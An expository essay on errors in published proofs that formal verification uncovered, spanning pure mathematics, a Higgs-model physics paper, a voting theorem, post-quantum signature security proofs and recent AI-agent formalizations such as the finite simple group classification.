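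The repair uses Roby's own idea of reducing everything to the whole-number case, which an existing proof sketch by other authors had also used. The step as written fails, but someone who knew the subject could find another argument. The Lean version took longer to finish, and in December 2025 the new argument still relied on one proposition that the formalizers had assumed as an axiom.

It's hard to know how much we can infer from this case about refereeing today. Fukui points out that external review became compulsory surprisingly late. Nature, for instance, did not require referee reports on every paper until 1973. A paper from the 1960s may have had a much lighter reading than Shchur's. But the case does show that decades of use do not guarantee that anyone has checked a theorem's proof. Mathematicians relied on Roby's theorem, which was true, and had little reason to go back to his Lemma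 8.

### Proofs that held up

Several of the best-known formalizations are not known to have exposed anything serious.

The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a finite list of configurations, which a computer checked. Many mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could check the list by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Rocq, which confirmed the theorem.

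The odd order theorem is about finite groups, which describe symmetries. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is "solvable", meaning that one can build it in stages from commutative groups. Their proof was about 250 pages long and became a foundation for the classification of all finite simple groups. Gonthier and colleagues finished formalizing it in 2012, also in Rocq, and this again confirmed the theorem.

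These results are reassuring about the two theorems but are weak evidence about the referees who first accepted them, because neither team started from the original paper. Gonthier used a simpler proof that four other mathematicians had published in 1997, with less than 3,000 lines of code. The odd order team worked mainly from two later books that had reorganized and simplified the argument. Hales notes that other projects formalize "polished second-generation proofs", while his own had to deal with a new one. Anyone who rewrites a long proof has a good chance of finding its mistakes, so by the time someone formalizes it, several experts have already checked it as Katz checked Wiles's proof.

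The Liquid Tensor Experiment did start from a new proof. In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalize a theorem from his lecture notes on joint work with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is part of an attempt to bring the methods of algebra to the spaces studied in analysis, and much of Scholze and Clausen's theory rests on it. Scholze was one of the most respected mathematicians in the world, and he wasn't sure that his proof was right. Six months later he announced in a post that the volunteers had verified "the entire part of the argument that I was unsure about" (quoted in Avigad 2023, *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*). They finished the rest on 14 July 2022.

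The proof was right, so the expert's doubt was unfounded this time. The result isn't evidence about referees, because no journal had refereed the lecture notes, but it does bear on how well someone who approves a proof understands it. Scholze wrote that when he issued the challenge he "did not understand why the argument worked". He worked it out only when the team had to formalize a good deal of geometry, which made him realize that the proof turns a hard problem about real numbers into an easier one about integers. Johan Commelin, one of the formalizers, also found an explicit construction that could replace a much more abstract one, which removed a whole area of topology from the argument. So an author can write a correct proof and follow each step without understanding why it works, and a referee who reads it in a couple of days is unlikely to understand it better.

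Two other recent proofs also passed. Thomas Bloom proved that if a set of whole numbers has positive density, meaning roughly that it contains a fixed share of all numbers, then it has a finite subset whose reciprocals add up to exactly 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 do. According to Avigad, Bloom and Bhavik Mehta verified the proof in Lean within a few months, while the paper was still under review. In late 2023 Tao and several collaborators formalized their proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets whose members have unusually few different sums. They began within days of releasing the proof and finished on 5 December. In both projects mathematicians helped check new work of their own that nobody had spent decades polishing. These proofs are therefore better evidence than the four colour and odd order theorems that good mathematicians can write long correct proofs,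 but both were verified before any referee had signed off.

### Are these only slips?

The table puts the cases in order of grade, with the most serious first.

| Result | Fault | Time in print before the correction | Grade | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma on smoothing routes in hyperbolic spaces | Condition on the endpoints left out | Up to 28 years | False as stated, but harmless | Add the condition |
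| Shchur's bound for the Morse lemma | Inequality pointing the wrong way | About 6 years | Broken proof | New argument at that step |
| Roby's theorem on divided powers | Misquoted rule for changing the number system | About 60 years | Broken proof | Same idea, rebuilt |
| Kepler conjecture, main estimate | Possible collision not ruled out | Under 3 years | Fillable gap | About 13 pages of new proof |
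| Kepler conjecture, other corrections | Mostly misprints, with a few unjustified claims | Under 3 years | Slips and some fillable gaps | List of corrections |
| Four colour theorem | Nothing serious known | – | – | – |
| Odd order theorem | Nothing serious known | – | – | – |
| Liquid Tensor theorem (not refereed) | Nothing serious known | – | – | – |
| Bloom's theorem (still under review) | Nothing serious known | – | – | – |

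Every main theorem on this list is true. The only false statement is a lemma that omits a condition everybody meets anyway, and specialists repaired the other mistakes once they knew about them. A mathematician could argue from this that referees do what matters, which is to keep out false theorems, and that formalizers are just being pedantic.

In a mailing-list exchange, Paulson, Eberl and other Isabelle users discussed how often proof assistants expose errors. Manuel Eberl thought it at most a slight exaggeration to say that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover some mistake, gap or missing case. But he added that most of these are easy to fix, and that people often don't regard them as real mistakes. If Eberl is right, nearly every non-trivial published proof contains something a proof assistant would reject, but it usually doesn't matter.

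Still, the objection doesn't work for the serious cases. Shchur's inequality took a new argument to repair, and the Kepler gap took thirteen pages from people who had known the proof for a decade. The objection also confuses how easy a fault is to fix with how easy it is to find, and an expert can't fix a fault that nobody has noticed. Trying the numbers 10 and 0 in Shchur's inequality would have shown that it was false, yet it stayed in print for about six years.

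The theorems were true, but that is also only limited reassurance about peer review, because mathematicians are good at guessing which statements are true. A referee who accepts a plausible theorem will usually be right about it even without checking the proof. Shchur's referee correctly judged that a bound of this form holds, but missed that the paper hadn't proved it. Knowing that the result holds is enough for someone who only wants to cite it, but a grader marking a proof step by step has to decide whether the reasoning is valid.

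### Why the list gives no error rate

These cases are not a random sample, so counting the rows doesn't justify concluding that referees miss serious faults in about half of all papers, or in hardly any.

Formalizing a proof by hand can take years, so people choose theorems carefully. Some pick a theorem because it is famous. A famous theorem has had many readers, and its proof has often gone through several editions, so these projects probably find fewer faults than they would in ordinary papers. Others pick a theorem because somebody is worried about it, which should raise the number of faults found. Avigad remarks that verification is most compelling when there is doubt about the original result, and both Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment began with doubts. Gouëzel formalized the Morse lemma because it belonged in a library he wanted other people to build on. The list isn't enough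 to tell which of these motives has had the largest effect on the number of faults found.

The choice of theorems probably also explains why no important false theorem appears in the table. Few people would spend years formalizing a statement unless they expected it to be true. The famous theorems they chose had also held up through years of use, which is how most mistakes are found. False theorems are more likely among obscure results, which until recently nobody would have bothered to formalize.

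Some of what formalizers find is never published. Gouëzel and Shchur's correction became well known because it was unusual. Eberl says that mathematicians generally don't publish the smaller mistakes they find, and that even when a mistake is less trivial, there is only about an even chance that the original authors will answer a polite email about it. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, suggested in the same exchange that users should perhaps keep a log of such events. Successful checks go unreported too, because a formalizer who finds no errors in a refereed paper has no correction to publish and often nothing to say beyond the fact that the formal proof exists. Abandoned projects are even harder to interpret, because the formalizer may have run out of time or got stuck on a false step.

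The missing successes matter most because we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many papers were checked. Four serious faults would be a rate of 10% if people had compared forty refereed papers with their formal versions, but only 0.1% if they had compared four thousand. Nobody has counted these comparisons, and it is unclear which ones should be included. A formalization tests the proof that the journal accepted only if it follows the published text line by line, and some formalizers, like Hales, replace the original argument with a better one.

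To estimate how often published proofs have gaps, someone would have to choose a batch of papers before knowing what was in them, formalize each one as written, and report every result, including when no gap was found. This was never realistic by hand, when a project like Flyspeck took twenty work-years.

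## Gaps found in cryptography, economics and physics

*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) proves that the main theorem on stability in a widely cited 2006 physics paper is false. People mostly formalize a theorem by hand because it is famous or because somebody doubts it, but Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath chose this paper for neither reason. Tooby-Smith works on Physlib, a library of physics in Lean, and wanted to add some standard results about a popular extension of the theory of the Higgs boson. The 2006 paper, whose formalization Tooby-Smith describes as a "tick-box exercise", seemed a good place to start because it was so mathematical that it looked easy to formalize and likely to be correct.

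### The two Higgs doublet model

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a field that assigns a pair of complex numbers to each point in space. The two Higgs doublet model adds a second. Its potential, V, gives the energy for each combination of values of the two fields. Physicists call the potential stable if V never goes below some fixed number. Otherwise, the fields could keep lowering their energy by growing larger, and the theory would have no lowest-energy state.

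The 2006 paper, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, reduces the question to a simple formula. Let K be the overall size of the two fields, and let k = (k₁, k₂, k₃) be a vector of length at most 1 that describes how they relate to each other. We can think of k as a direction. Then

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ are functions that depend on the model's parameters. When K is large, the K² term dominates. If J₄ is negative in some direction, V therefore falls without limit in that direction. If J₄ is positive in every direction, V has a floor. The awkward case is when J₄ is never negative but equals zero in some direction, because J₂ then decides what happens there. The paper's condition was that in every direction either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. Maniatis and colleagues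 said that this was both necessary and sufficient for stability.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It guarantees that V has a lowest value in each direction, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive. But there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values can fall without limit as J₄ approaches zero. This can't happen if J₄ is positive everywhere, because J₄ then can't get arbitrarily close to zero. It can happen only in what the paper calls the marginal case, where J₂ and J₄ are both zero in some direction.

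Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is also zero and the condition holds. At a small angle t from that direction, where k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t, the lowest value of V is about −100 when t = 0.1 and about −10,000 when t = 0.01. It keeps falling as t shrinks, so V has no lower bound. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential meets the 2006 condition and is unstable, and remarked that many readers would naively think it was stable.

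The mistake is easy to make because looking at one direction at a time is a normal way to study these potentials. *Theory and phenomenology of two-Higgs-doublet models* (2011), a review, correctly recommends it as a simple way to find necessary conditions. The error is to assume that a potential with a lower bound in each direction must have a single lower bound that holds in all of them.

Maniatis and colleagues have accepted the correction and thank Tooby-Smith in a revised version of their paper. In the marginal case, they now require a single constant C such that J₂² ≤ C·J₄ wherever J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, which keeps the potential from becoming arbitrarily negative. They say the error affected only the marginal case. Tooby-Smith also expects little effect on later work, since marginal potentials lie on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials, and many authors consider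 only the K² term.

On the four-level scale this is a false theorem, and it matters more than the false lemma about hyperbolic spaces, because everyone who used that lemma met its missing condition anyway. As far as Tooby-Smith knows, it is also the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization. This was one of the first research-level physics papers anyone tried to formalize, so Tooby-Smith worries that many others would fail too. One paper can't establish an error rate, but the worry is reasonable because Tooby-Smith picked this paper expecting it to be correct, whereas projects like Flyspeck began with doubts.

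### The last paragraph of an economics proof

The social choice theorem that Manuel Eberl formalized had a different kind of fault. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, studied voting rules that pick the winner by lottery. One such rule, random dictatorship, elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, which only works if every voter has a single favourite. Their theorem is that, with at least four voters and four options, no rule can match random dictatorship when every voter has a single favourite, also handle voters who are indifferent between some options, and have four desirable properties. The rule would have to treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, be efficient (no other lottery is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else) and be strategyproof (no voter can get a better lottery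 by lying).

Nearly all of the proof is about exactly four voters and four options. This part works through 13 sets of preferences until it reaches a contradiction, and Eberl formalized it in Isabelle without trouble. The final paragraph extends the result to larger elections. If a suitable rule existed for ten voters, for example, it could be applied to an election with four by adding six voters who are indifferent between all the options. If the resulting four-voter rule has all the required properties, it contradicts the first part of the proof.

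The economists wrote that it is "easily verified" that the smaller rule inherits four listed properties. They left out a fifth, agreement with random dictatorship, which the smaller rule may not inherit. The six extra voters have no favourite, so random dictatorship isn't defined for the ten-voter election, and the ten-voter rule can produce any result there. The last of the 13 steps uses this fifth property, so the contradiction depends on it.

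In *Verifying Randomised Social Choice*, Eberl says the economists had described this step only roughly because it is usually not very interesting. They acknowledged the mistake and published a corrigendum, which adds the assumption that the rule ignores voters who are indifferent between all alternatives. In the mailing-list exchange with Paulson and colleagues, Eberl reported that the proof "could not be easily repaired" and that the eventual solution was to prove a stronger result with a much more complicated argument.

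The stronger theorem drops random dictatorship. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, showed that no rule has the other four properties when there are at least four voters and four options. Four voters can rank four options in 31,640,625 ways if ties are allowed. That is too many to examine together, so they searched for a small collection of these sets of preferences on which the four properties already contradict each other, and found one with 47. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, confirmed the contradiction.

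An unverified Java program had generated the list of conditions, so Eberl rebuilt the argument in Isabelle. He then turned it into a proof that people can read, though Brandl and colleagues call it "tedious to check". The new theorem implies the old one, so the old theorem was true even though its proof was broken.

Formalization doesn't always turn up problems in this field. Wiedijk formalized a proof of Arrow's theorem, the most famous impossibility result about voting, in three days after a false start of about two days, and called the work "uneventful". This fits the pattern in pure mathematics, where famous theorems with polished proofs have held up well.

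### Dilithium and the discarded signatures

A security proof in cryptography usually shows how to turn any program that breaks a scheme into one that solves a problem believed to be too hard for any computer. This conversion is called a reduction. If the second program succeeds only a millionth as often as the first, the proof guarantees much less security than if they succeed about equally often. Designers use the calculated guarantee to justify the sizes of their keys and signatures, so a mistake in a small term of the calculation can matter even if the scheme is basically sound.

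In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a competition for cryptography that could resist quantum computers. In 2022 it chose several methods, including two digital signature methods, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, whose published proofs both turned out to have gaps.

Dilithium is based on a three-step exchange. Someone who wants to prove their identity sends a value w, receives a random challenge c, and sends back a response z that requires a secret key to compute. The Fiat–Shamir method turns this exchange into a signature by computing c from w and the message with a hash function, which scrambles its input into an unpredictable value. In Dilithium, some responses would leak information about the secret key, so the signer discards them and tries again with a new w. This is why the method is called Fiat–Shamir with aborts.

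A security proof has to show that seeing genuine signatures doesn't help a forger. Usually, the proof replaces the signer with a simulator that doesn't have the key and shows that the forger can't tell the difference. It treats the hash function as a huge table of random entries. The simulator picks the challenge first, constructs a signature to match, and then writes that challenge into the table.

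The published proofs went wrong in this last step because they did not account for a bias in the simulator's table. A real signer's discarded attempts also have entries in the table, but the simulator writes entries only for successful attempts, so its table contains slightly too many challenges that lead to success. This bias is probably tiny, but a forger could in principle detect it, so a proof has to bound it.

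In *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* (2023), Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues reported a gap in a 2018 proof by Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Schaffner, which they had found while trying to formalize a variant of that proof. Those three confirmed the gap, and it seemed to have no simple patch. A 2012 proof by Lyubashevsky had the same gap, but its final bound was still correct because other parts of the estimate were so loose. Another team found the problem independently at about the same time.

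Barbosa and colleagues repaired the proof by adding an intermediate stage in which the simulator also records the discarded attempts, which removes the bias. They then delete the extra entries, and a forger could notice the deletion only by guessing a value of w that nobody had revealed. The new bound is weaker than the one in the 2018 paper, but they calculated that Dilithium's existing parameters leave enough room for it. Although the original proof was broken, the scheme was still secure as far as anyone knew. Lee (2023), one of the team, told NIST's public forum that the parameters did not need to change, and warned that many other papers might be affected.

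The machine-checked version takes about 6,000 lines in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant designed for cryptography. It covers only attackers with ordinary computers, because EasyCrypt's support for reasoning about quantum attackers was still under development. The team proved the quantum case by hand. The limitation matters because the scheme is meant to resist quantum computers, but Barbosa and colleagues argue that the two proofs are similar enough to give high confidence in both.

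### SPHINCS+ and its careful readers

People found the gap in the SPHINCS+ proof by reading it, and formalization came later. SPHINCS+ relies on chains of hash values. With the usual settings, the signer starts from a secret value, applies a hash function 15 times and publishes the result. To sign a digit from 0 to 15, the signer reveals the value after that many steps, and anyone can apply the remaining steps and check that they lead to the published result. A checksum forces a forger who changes the message to go backwards along at least one chain. This means finding an input that produces a known output, which should be practically impossible.

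To prove this, one can plant a hard puzzle somewhere in a chain and let the forger solve it. But the reduction has to guess which position the forger will attack, and the chance of guessing wrong makes the guarantee much weaker. A proof published in 2019 avoided guessing and so was "tight", meaning that the reduction lost very little security. It relied on the claim that a forger who went backwards would probably arrive at a different input from the signer's with the same output, which would also break the hash function. The argument fails when the signer's input is itself an output of the hash function, as every value in a chain after the first is.

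The flaw came from the proof for the chains. *Security analysis of the W-OTS+ signature scheme* (Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov, 2020) examined that proof in detail. Nobody managed to turn the flaw into an attack. An older, looser proof remained, but it was too weak to justify the parameters the designers had chosen.

Hülsing and Kudinov (2022), in *Recovering the tight security proof of SPHINCS+*, repaired the proof without changing the scheme. They noticed that SPHINCS+ uses its chains only to sign values that the signer has generated. The reduction therefore has these values in advance and can put the puzzle in the right place without guessing. The new bound is worse than the original by a factor of 16, or four bits of security, and a tight numerical guarantee also depends on a conjecture about hash functions. Hülsing and Kudinov described such proofs as "extremely complex" and therefore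 error-prone, and recommended formal verification as the next step.

Barbosa, Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues did this in EasyCrypt in *A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified*, after first rewriting the argument in much more detail and in separate parts. They point out that the original error had survived several years of intense scrutiny. It had also affected XMSS, a related scheme that NIST had already standardized. An attacker can influence what the chains in XMSS sign, so the same repair didn't work there and XMSS needed its own new proof.

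### When the scheme fails too

Some errors in security proofs hide real weaknesses. The cryptographer Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, keeps a list of mistakes in published proofs that includes worse cases than Dilithium and SPHINCS+. OCB2 was an international standard for encrypting data and detecting tampering. Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a mistake in its security proof and demonstrated practical attacks. Two teams independently found that XCB, a method used for disk encryption, lacks the security its designers had claimed to prove.

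| Scheme | Flawed proof published | Error reported | Who found it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | Readers | Proof and scheme |
| XCB | 2007 | 2024 | Two teams of readers | Proof and scheme |
| Dilithium's signing method | 2012 and 2018 | 2023 | Formalizers, and another team independently | Proof only |
| XMSS | 2016 | 2020 | Readers | Proof only |
| SPHINCS+ | 2019 | 2020 | Readers | Proof only |

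We can't calculate an error rate from Bernstein's list, because it contains only errors and he doesn't claim it is complete. The list does show that expert readers without a proof assistant can find serious faults, sometimes after more than a decade, and that corrections can be slow. In 2018 Bernstein and Edoardo Persichetti published counterexamples, which rely on a plausible assumption, to two theorems from a 2017 cryptography paper. Its authors added an erratum online in 2021. Bernstein blames journals and conferences as well as authors. He says the history of one 1999 proof illustrates how broken reviewing before publication is.

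### Why these proofs are harder to referee

A referee in pure mathematics can often concentrate on the step where earlier attempts got stuck. This works less well for a security proof, which may consist of a long series of small changes to an imaginary contest between an attacker and a defender. Each change looks harmless, and the referee has to check that the proof accounts for every tiny advantage it gives the attacker. The proof with 47 sets of preferences is similar, in that a patient reader could check every step but would learn little from most of them.

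Cryptographers also publish many of their results at conferences, where reviewers have to reach a verdict by a fixed date and can't spend a summer on one paper, the way Katz did on Wiles's proof. Page limits make checking harder still, because authors have to move material out of the proceedings version. Hülsing and Kudinov, for example, left part of their analysis of hash functions to a longer version "due to space constraints". Programming-language researchers work under similar conditions, and a group who rebuilt nine of that field's conference papers on a computer found mistakes in all nine.

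But deadlines can't be the whole explanation, because the Higgs paper and the economics paper both appeared in journals. Neither mistake was in an especially long calculation. The economists had called their step easy, and Maniatis and colleagues had used a familiar way of looking at a potential. To catch either mistake, a referee would have had to check a passage that looked fine.

The harm from a broken proof varies much more in these fields than in pure mathematics. The economics theorem was true, so anyone who had relied on it was still right. The mistake about the Higgs potential matters only at the boundary, but other errors in physics could do more harm. Bernstein lists a 2010 proof in quantum information theory by Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio, who joined five other researchers in 2022 to point out an error in it. The group wrote that the main result was no longer known to hold,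 which "puts into question a number of established results".

Designers in cryptography rely on a theorem's exact bound, so a roughly correct theorem isn't enough. Dilithium's designers were able to keep its parameters only because they left enough room for a weaker guarantee. Otherwise the designers would have had to choose between larger parameters and a security claim they couldn't prove. People who relied on OCB2 were worse off, because attackers could break that standard in practice.

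Barbosa and colleagues say that the Dilithium gap would have been found earlier if anyone had formally verified one of the affected works, especially the submission to NIST. This is plausible, since they found the gap as soon as they tried. It is also a fairly strong criticism of human review in this case, because experts in a public competition had just been looking for reasons to reject Dilithium.

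## Formalizing whole bodies of proof

Referees judge papers one at a time and usually trust the results each paper cites. Suppose a theorem needs every one of 500 papers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault. The chance that the whole chain is sound is then 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Until 2026 nobody could check a real chain of that length. AI systems have since formalized the classification of finite simple groups, Fermat's Last Theorem and a central part of a famous result in quantum computing. These projects give the best evidence so far on what happens to a fault when mathematicians build on it for decades.

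### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same afterwards. Mathematicians can break any finite group into factors called simple groups, much as they break whole numbers into primes. The classification theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. No referee ever read the whole of the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

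Specialists have found large gaps in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the case of quasithin groups stayed open for more than two decades after mathematicians announced the theorem, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it with a two-volume proof. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another omitted case, and neither repair added a group to the list.

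In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete formalization in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books and say they followed the first-generation proof rather than the more orderly rewrite that specialists are still working on. This makes the project a better test of refereed papers than the four colour and odd order formalizations, which both started from later, polished versions.

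### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious fault Axiom reported was in a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In the classification, mathematicians identify an unknown simple group by studying its involutions, which are symmetries that undo themselves when repeated, like a half turn. For each involution, they look at its centralizer, the smaller group of all symmetries that commute with it. If they recognize the centralizer, they can often work out the whole group.

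A centralizer is harder to recognize when it contains certain extra pieces. For a finite group G, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements ("normal" means, roughly, that G can be divided by it). In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) defines G as unbalanced if it has an involution t, with centralizer C, such that O(C) is not contained in O(G).

For example, the group G of even permutations of seven objects is simple and unbalanced. Let t swap objects 1 and 2 and swap 3 and 4. Anything that commutes with t permutes objects 5, 6 and 7 among themselves, so the three rotations of those objects, including the identity, form a normal subgroup of the centralizer of t. That subgroup has an odd number of elements, but O(G) contains only the identity, because the only other normal subgroup of G is G itself, which has an even number of elements.

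The theorem classifies the groups in which this happens. The rest of the proof then only has to cover the other simple groups, which have no such pieces.

Cook writes that the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. Like Shchur's, the proof was broken. Axiom's team proved the theorem by another route and devoted the project's accompanying paper to it. The theorem and the classification are therefore true, but the faulty proof had been in print for 40 years. Of the cases covered so far, only Roby's mistake about divided powers lasted longer.

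### What the other errors were

Axiom says most of the problems its agents met were minor, such as misprints, table errors and missing hypotheses. It separates these from 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record", of which the Unbalanced Group Theorem was the most substantial. Самойлова (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, adds that the 34 include statements to which the agents found counterexamples, and that group theorists who knew the original proof took part in the work.

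So 34 counts only the problems that Axiom thought worth singling out. The total number of errors is much larger, and Axiom calls its full list of errata "lengthy". A deviation could be a false lemma, a broken proof or a large but fillable gap, so we can't tell from the count how many serious faults the referees let through.

Specialists already knew that this literature contained small errors. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, who are writing the second-generation proof, keep a public list of corrections to their volumes and thank 18 people by name for finding errors.

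The project by Nie and colleagues gives a closer look at such errors. Over about seven months, they used AI agents to formalize several early parts of the classification, including the odd order theorem, for which they worked from the same two books as Gonthier's team. Both books print M instead of H in one definition. The agents tried repeatedly to prove a proposition that used this definition and gave up, and a person then found the misprint by reading the proof. The misprint is minor, but comparing the two books would not have revealed it.

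A lemma in one of the books, by Thomas Peterfalvi, is true only if a certain group has an odd number of elements, but the lemma doesn't state this condition. Peterfalvi applies it only where the condition is already known to hold, so the omission did no harm. The lemma about smoothing routes in hyperbolic spaces had the same kind of fault.

The agents also found counterexamples to a theorem as printed in a standard textbook by Bertram Huppert. The theorem lists every kind of subgroup that a certain family of groups can have, and one entry puts a factor of 2 in the wrong condition. For example, the group of even permutations of six objects belongs to this family and contains a copy of the group of all permutations of three objects, but the printed list omits this subgroup. The correct theorem is old and well known, so an expert would probably have used the right version from memory.

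### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's September 2026 formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem proves the theorem in its usual form. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the code with the papers behind the classical proof. One AI agent reported the differences, and a second checked each report against both the paper and the code.

The Lean proof follows the classical strategy. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for a suitable prime p, the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would define a strange elliptic curve called a Frey curve. The method Wiles introduced shows that this curve is modular, meaning that counting its points gives the same numbers as the coefficients of a very symmetric function called a modular form. A further theorem produces a nonzero modular form in a space where the only form is zero, which is a contradiction.

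The intermediate results often differ from those in the papers. For instance, a standard survey by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor defines a modular curve geometrically, whereas the Lean definition only requires the coefficients to match at the relevant primes. Asher did not find a formal proof connecting the two definitions. Some other results apply only to Frey curves, although the papers prove them more generally. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error in the literature or in Lean.

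That is reassuring about the theorem. It also fits the proof's history, since Katz's questions exposed the main flaw before publication and many experts have studied the argument since. It is weaker evidence about the papers, because a formalizer who proves only the case needed for Frey curves won't notice if the general theorem fails for some other curve. The formalizers who found Roby's mistake, by contrast, were working on divided powers in general.

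### The 25 gap notes

The third project, on the theorem MIP\*=RE, kept the best records. The theorem is about a referee with limited computing power who questions two provers. The provers can't communicate, but they share quantum entanglement. By questioning them, the referee can verify a "yes" answer to any problem for which a computer would confirm the "yes" given enough time.

The proof relies on a test in which the referee asks the provers for values of a polynomial at random points and along random lines. If the provers usually pass, they must behave almost as if they had agreed on a single polynomial. The proof for an earlier version of this test had a gap, which affected four later results, including the original proof of MIP\*=RE. Mathematicians then replaced that version with a weaker test, which was enough to recover MIP\*=RE and one of the other three results.

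In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) formalized the hundred-page proof for the replacement test in 63 days. AI agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean code. Whenever the written proof and the code seemed to disagree, an agent had to file a "gap note", and people then decided which was wrong. A co-author of the written proof helped check the results.

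There were 25 notes. By the team's own count, nine turned out to involve no discrepancy, thirteen led to repairs of the formalization, and three led to corrected theorem statements. This makes the paper look better than it was, because many of the thirteen "repairs" put right something in the paper's argument. If we sort the notes by where the problem came from, the result is different:

| Source of the problem | Notes |
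|---|---|
| No real discrepancy (including one harmless misprint) | 9 |
| The formalization only | 4 |
| A statement in the paper | 3 |
| A numerical bound in the paper | 6 |
| A boundary case that the paper did not treat | 3 |

So about half the notes trace back to the paper. One of its faulty bounds closely resembles Tao's n = 3 error. The proof goes up one variable at a time, and at each step it needs

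(1 + 1/(100m)) · (m² + 3) ≤ (m + 1)²

where m is the number of variables. This holds for every m from 2 upwards, but for m = 1 the left side is 1.01 × 4 = 4.04 and the right side is 4. The agents fixed it with a sharper estimate.

Two notes concern the main theorem's hypotheses. The paper requires the whole number k in the theorem to be at least md, where d limits the degree of the polynomial, but the proof needs k to be at least 400md. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a typographical error. The printed condition also allows k = 0 when d = 0. The theorem's error bound is then zero, which would falsely imply that provers who sometimes fail the test must agree perfectly.

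The third faulty statement is that one can turn any incomplete measurement into a complete one without changing the probabilities of its outcomes. A counterexample is a measurement whose only listed outcome never occurs. In a complete measurement some listed outcome must occur, so that outcome's probability would have to rise from 0 to 1. The statement becomes correct if the new measurement can also be incomplete.

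Apart from the stricter conditions on k, these faults did not change the main theorem's conclusion or its final error bound. It is unclear how thoroughly anyone had refereed the paper, so they are better evidence of the errors expert authors leave in a long calculation than of the errors referees miss.

### Errors per hundred pages

| Body of proof | Pages | What the count includes | Count | Per 100 pages |
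|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | About 15,000 | "Noteworthy" deviations | 34 | 0.2 |
| Two books on the odd order theorem and related results (Nie and colleagues) | 276 | Faults given as examples, counting the shared misprint twice | 3 | 1.1 |
| Polynomial test for MIP\*=RE (Lu and colleagues) | About 100 | Gap notes that trace back to the paper | 12 | 12 |

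The highest rate is more than fifty times the lowest, mostly because the teams counted different things. Axiom left out minor errors, whereas Lu and colleagues filed a note when a constant should have been 42 instead of 40. Nie and colleagues went back through their logs for representative examples and say they may have missed some. The type of mathematics probably matters too, since a proof full of explicit error bounds has many more numbers to get wrong.

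These figures count faults in published work, so none of them is a false acceptance rate. The classification figure of one fault every 440 pages also counts all faults equally, although one of the 34 was enough to break the published proof of a theorem that the whole classification needed.

### Why the theorems survived

All three main results turned out to be true, although at least two of the published proofs contained real faults. Something other than sound reasoning must therefore explain why the faulty proofs still reached true results.

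Part of the answer is that many proofs have room to spare. In the polynomial test, one intermediate error term should have been 46k²m instead of 46km, which is much larger when k is large. But the next stage of the proof allowed for a total of 100k²m, so the correct figure still fitted. The final bound was also far weaker than it needed to be, and Lu and colleagues later improved it considerably with almost the same argument. Lyubashevsky's 2012 bound for Dilithium's signing method survived its gap for a similar reason.

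Important theorems also tend to have more than one possible proof. In 1986 Bernard Perron and Frank Quinn independently proved a theorem about deforming four-dimensional spaces. David Gabai and coauthors later found that Quinn had justified a key step incorrectly, and they supplied different arguments that avoid it. Gadgil (2026), in *Not Lean in the wild*, pointed the Lean community to this example, in which people found the mistake without a proof assistant. The Unbalanced Group Theorem also had another proof, although someone had to work it out.

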